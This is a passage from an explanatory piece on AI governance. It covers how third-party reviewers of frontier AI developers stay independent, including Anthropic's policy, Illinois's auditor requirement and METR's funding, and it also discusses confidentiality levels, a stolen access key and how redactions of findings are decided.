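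Anthropic's policy is stricter on this point. A reviewer needs the Trust's approval and may not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue, reputation and success. An audit firm whose only clients were frontier developers would fail this test but could still qualify in Illinois. The people conducting the review, and their managers, may not hold a financial interest in Anthropic or have a family member, romantic partner or housemate who works there. The policy does not exclude friends, so the "strong social ties" that METR has acknowledged would not necessarily disqualify its staff.

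Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take a job at a company they have assessed, as American rules require in banking supervision and auditing. Both measures have drawbacks in a field with few experts. Each new evaluator has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and fewer people will become evaluators if the job limits where they can work next.

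METR has largely removed payment as a source of pressure. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It relies on donations, refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It does accept substantial free use of the companies' models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so losing a company's goodwill probably wouldn't threaten its finances. But METR couldn't replace its access to that company's internal records, because no other organisation can provide them.

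Illinois will require companies to admit an auditor, but lets them choose and pay that auditor. METR is financially independent but can get access only when a company invites it. A state could combine required access with financial independence by assigning auditors itself and recovering the cost from developers, who will already pay fees to cover the administration of Illinois's act.

A reviewer with broad access also becomes a target for anyone who wants the companies' secrets. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename. Attackers stole a METR access key for public models in 2026 and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Reading the most dangerous material on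 the developer's premises reduces the risk of theft but hinders the reviewer's work, as described above.

Companies mostly decide on the redactions too. Amodei has proposed that a company should be able to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. But many unfavourable findings are also commercially sensitive. A customer might well leave a company after reading that its monitoring doesn't work. This rule depends on the company's restraint unless someone else can reject a redaction, as the European Medicines Agency can for drug trials.

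Reviewers can at least describe what is missing. When a reader asked about the redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed them: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of them had affected METR's conclusions. The list revealed no secrets, but readers could use it to judge for themselves whether redactions of that kind might matter, which a general assurance would not have allowed.
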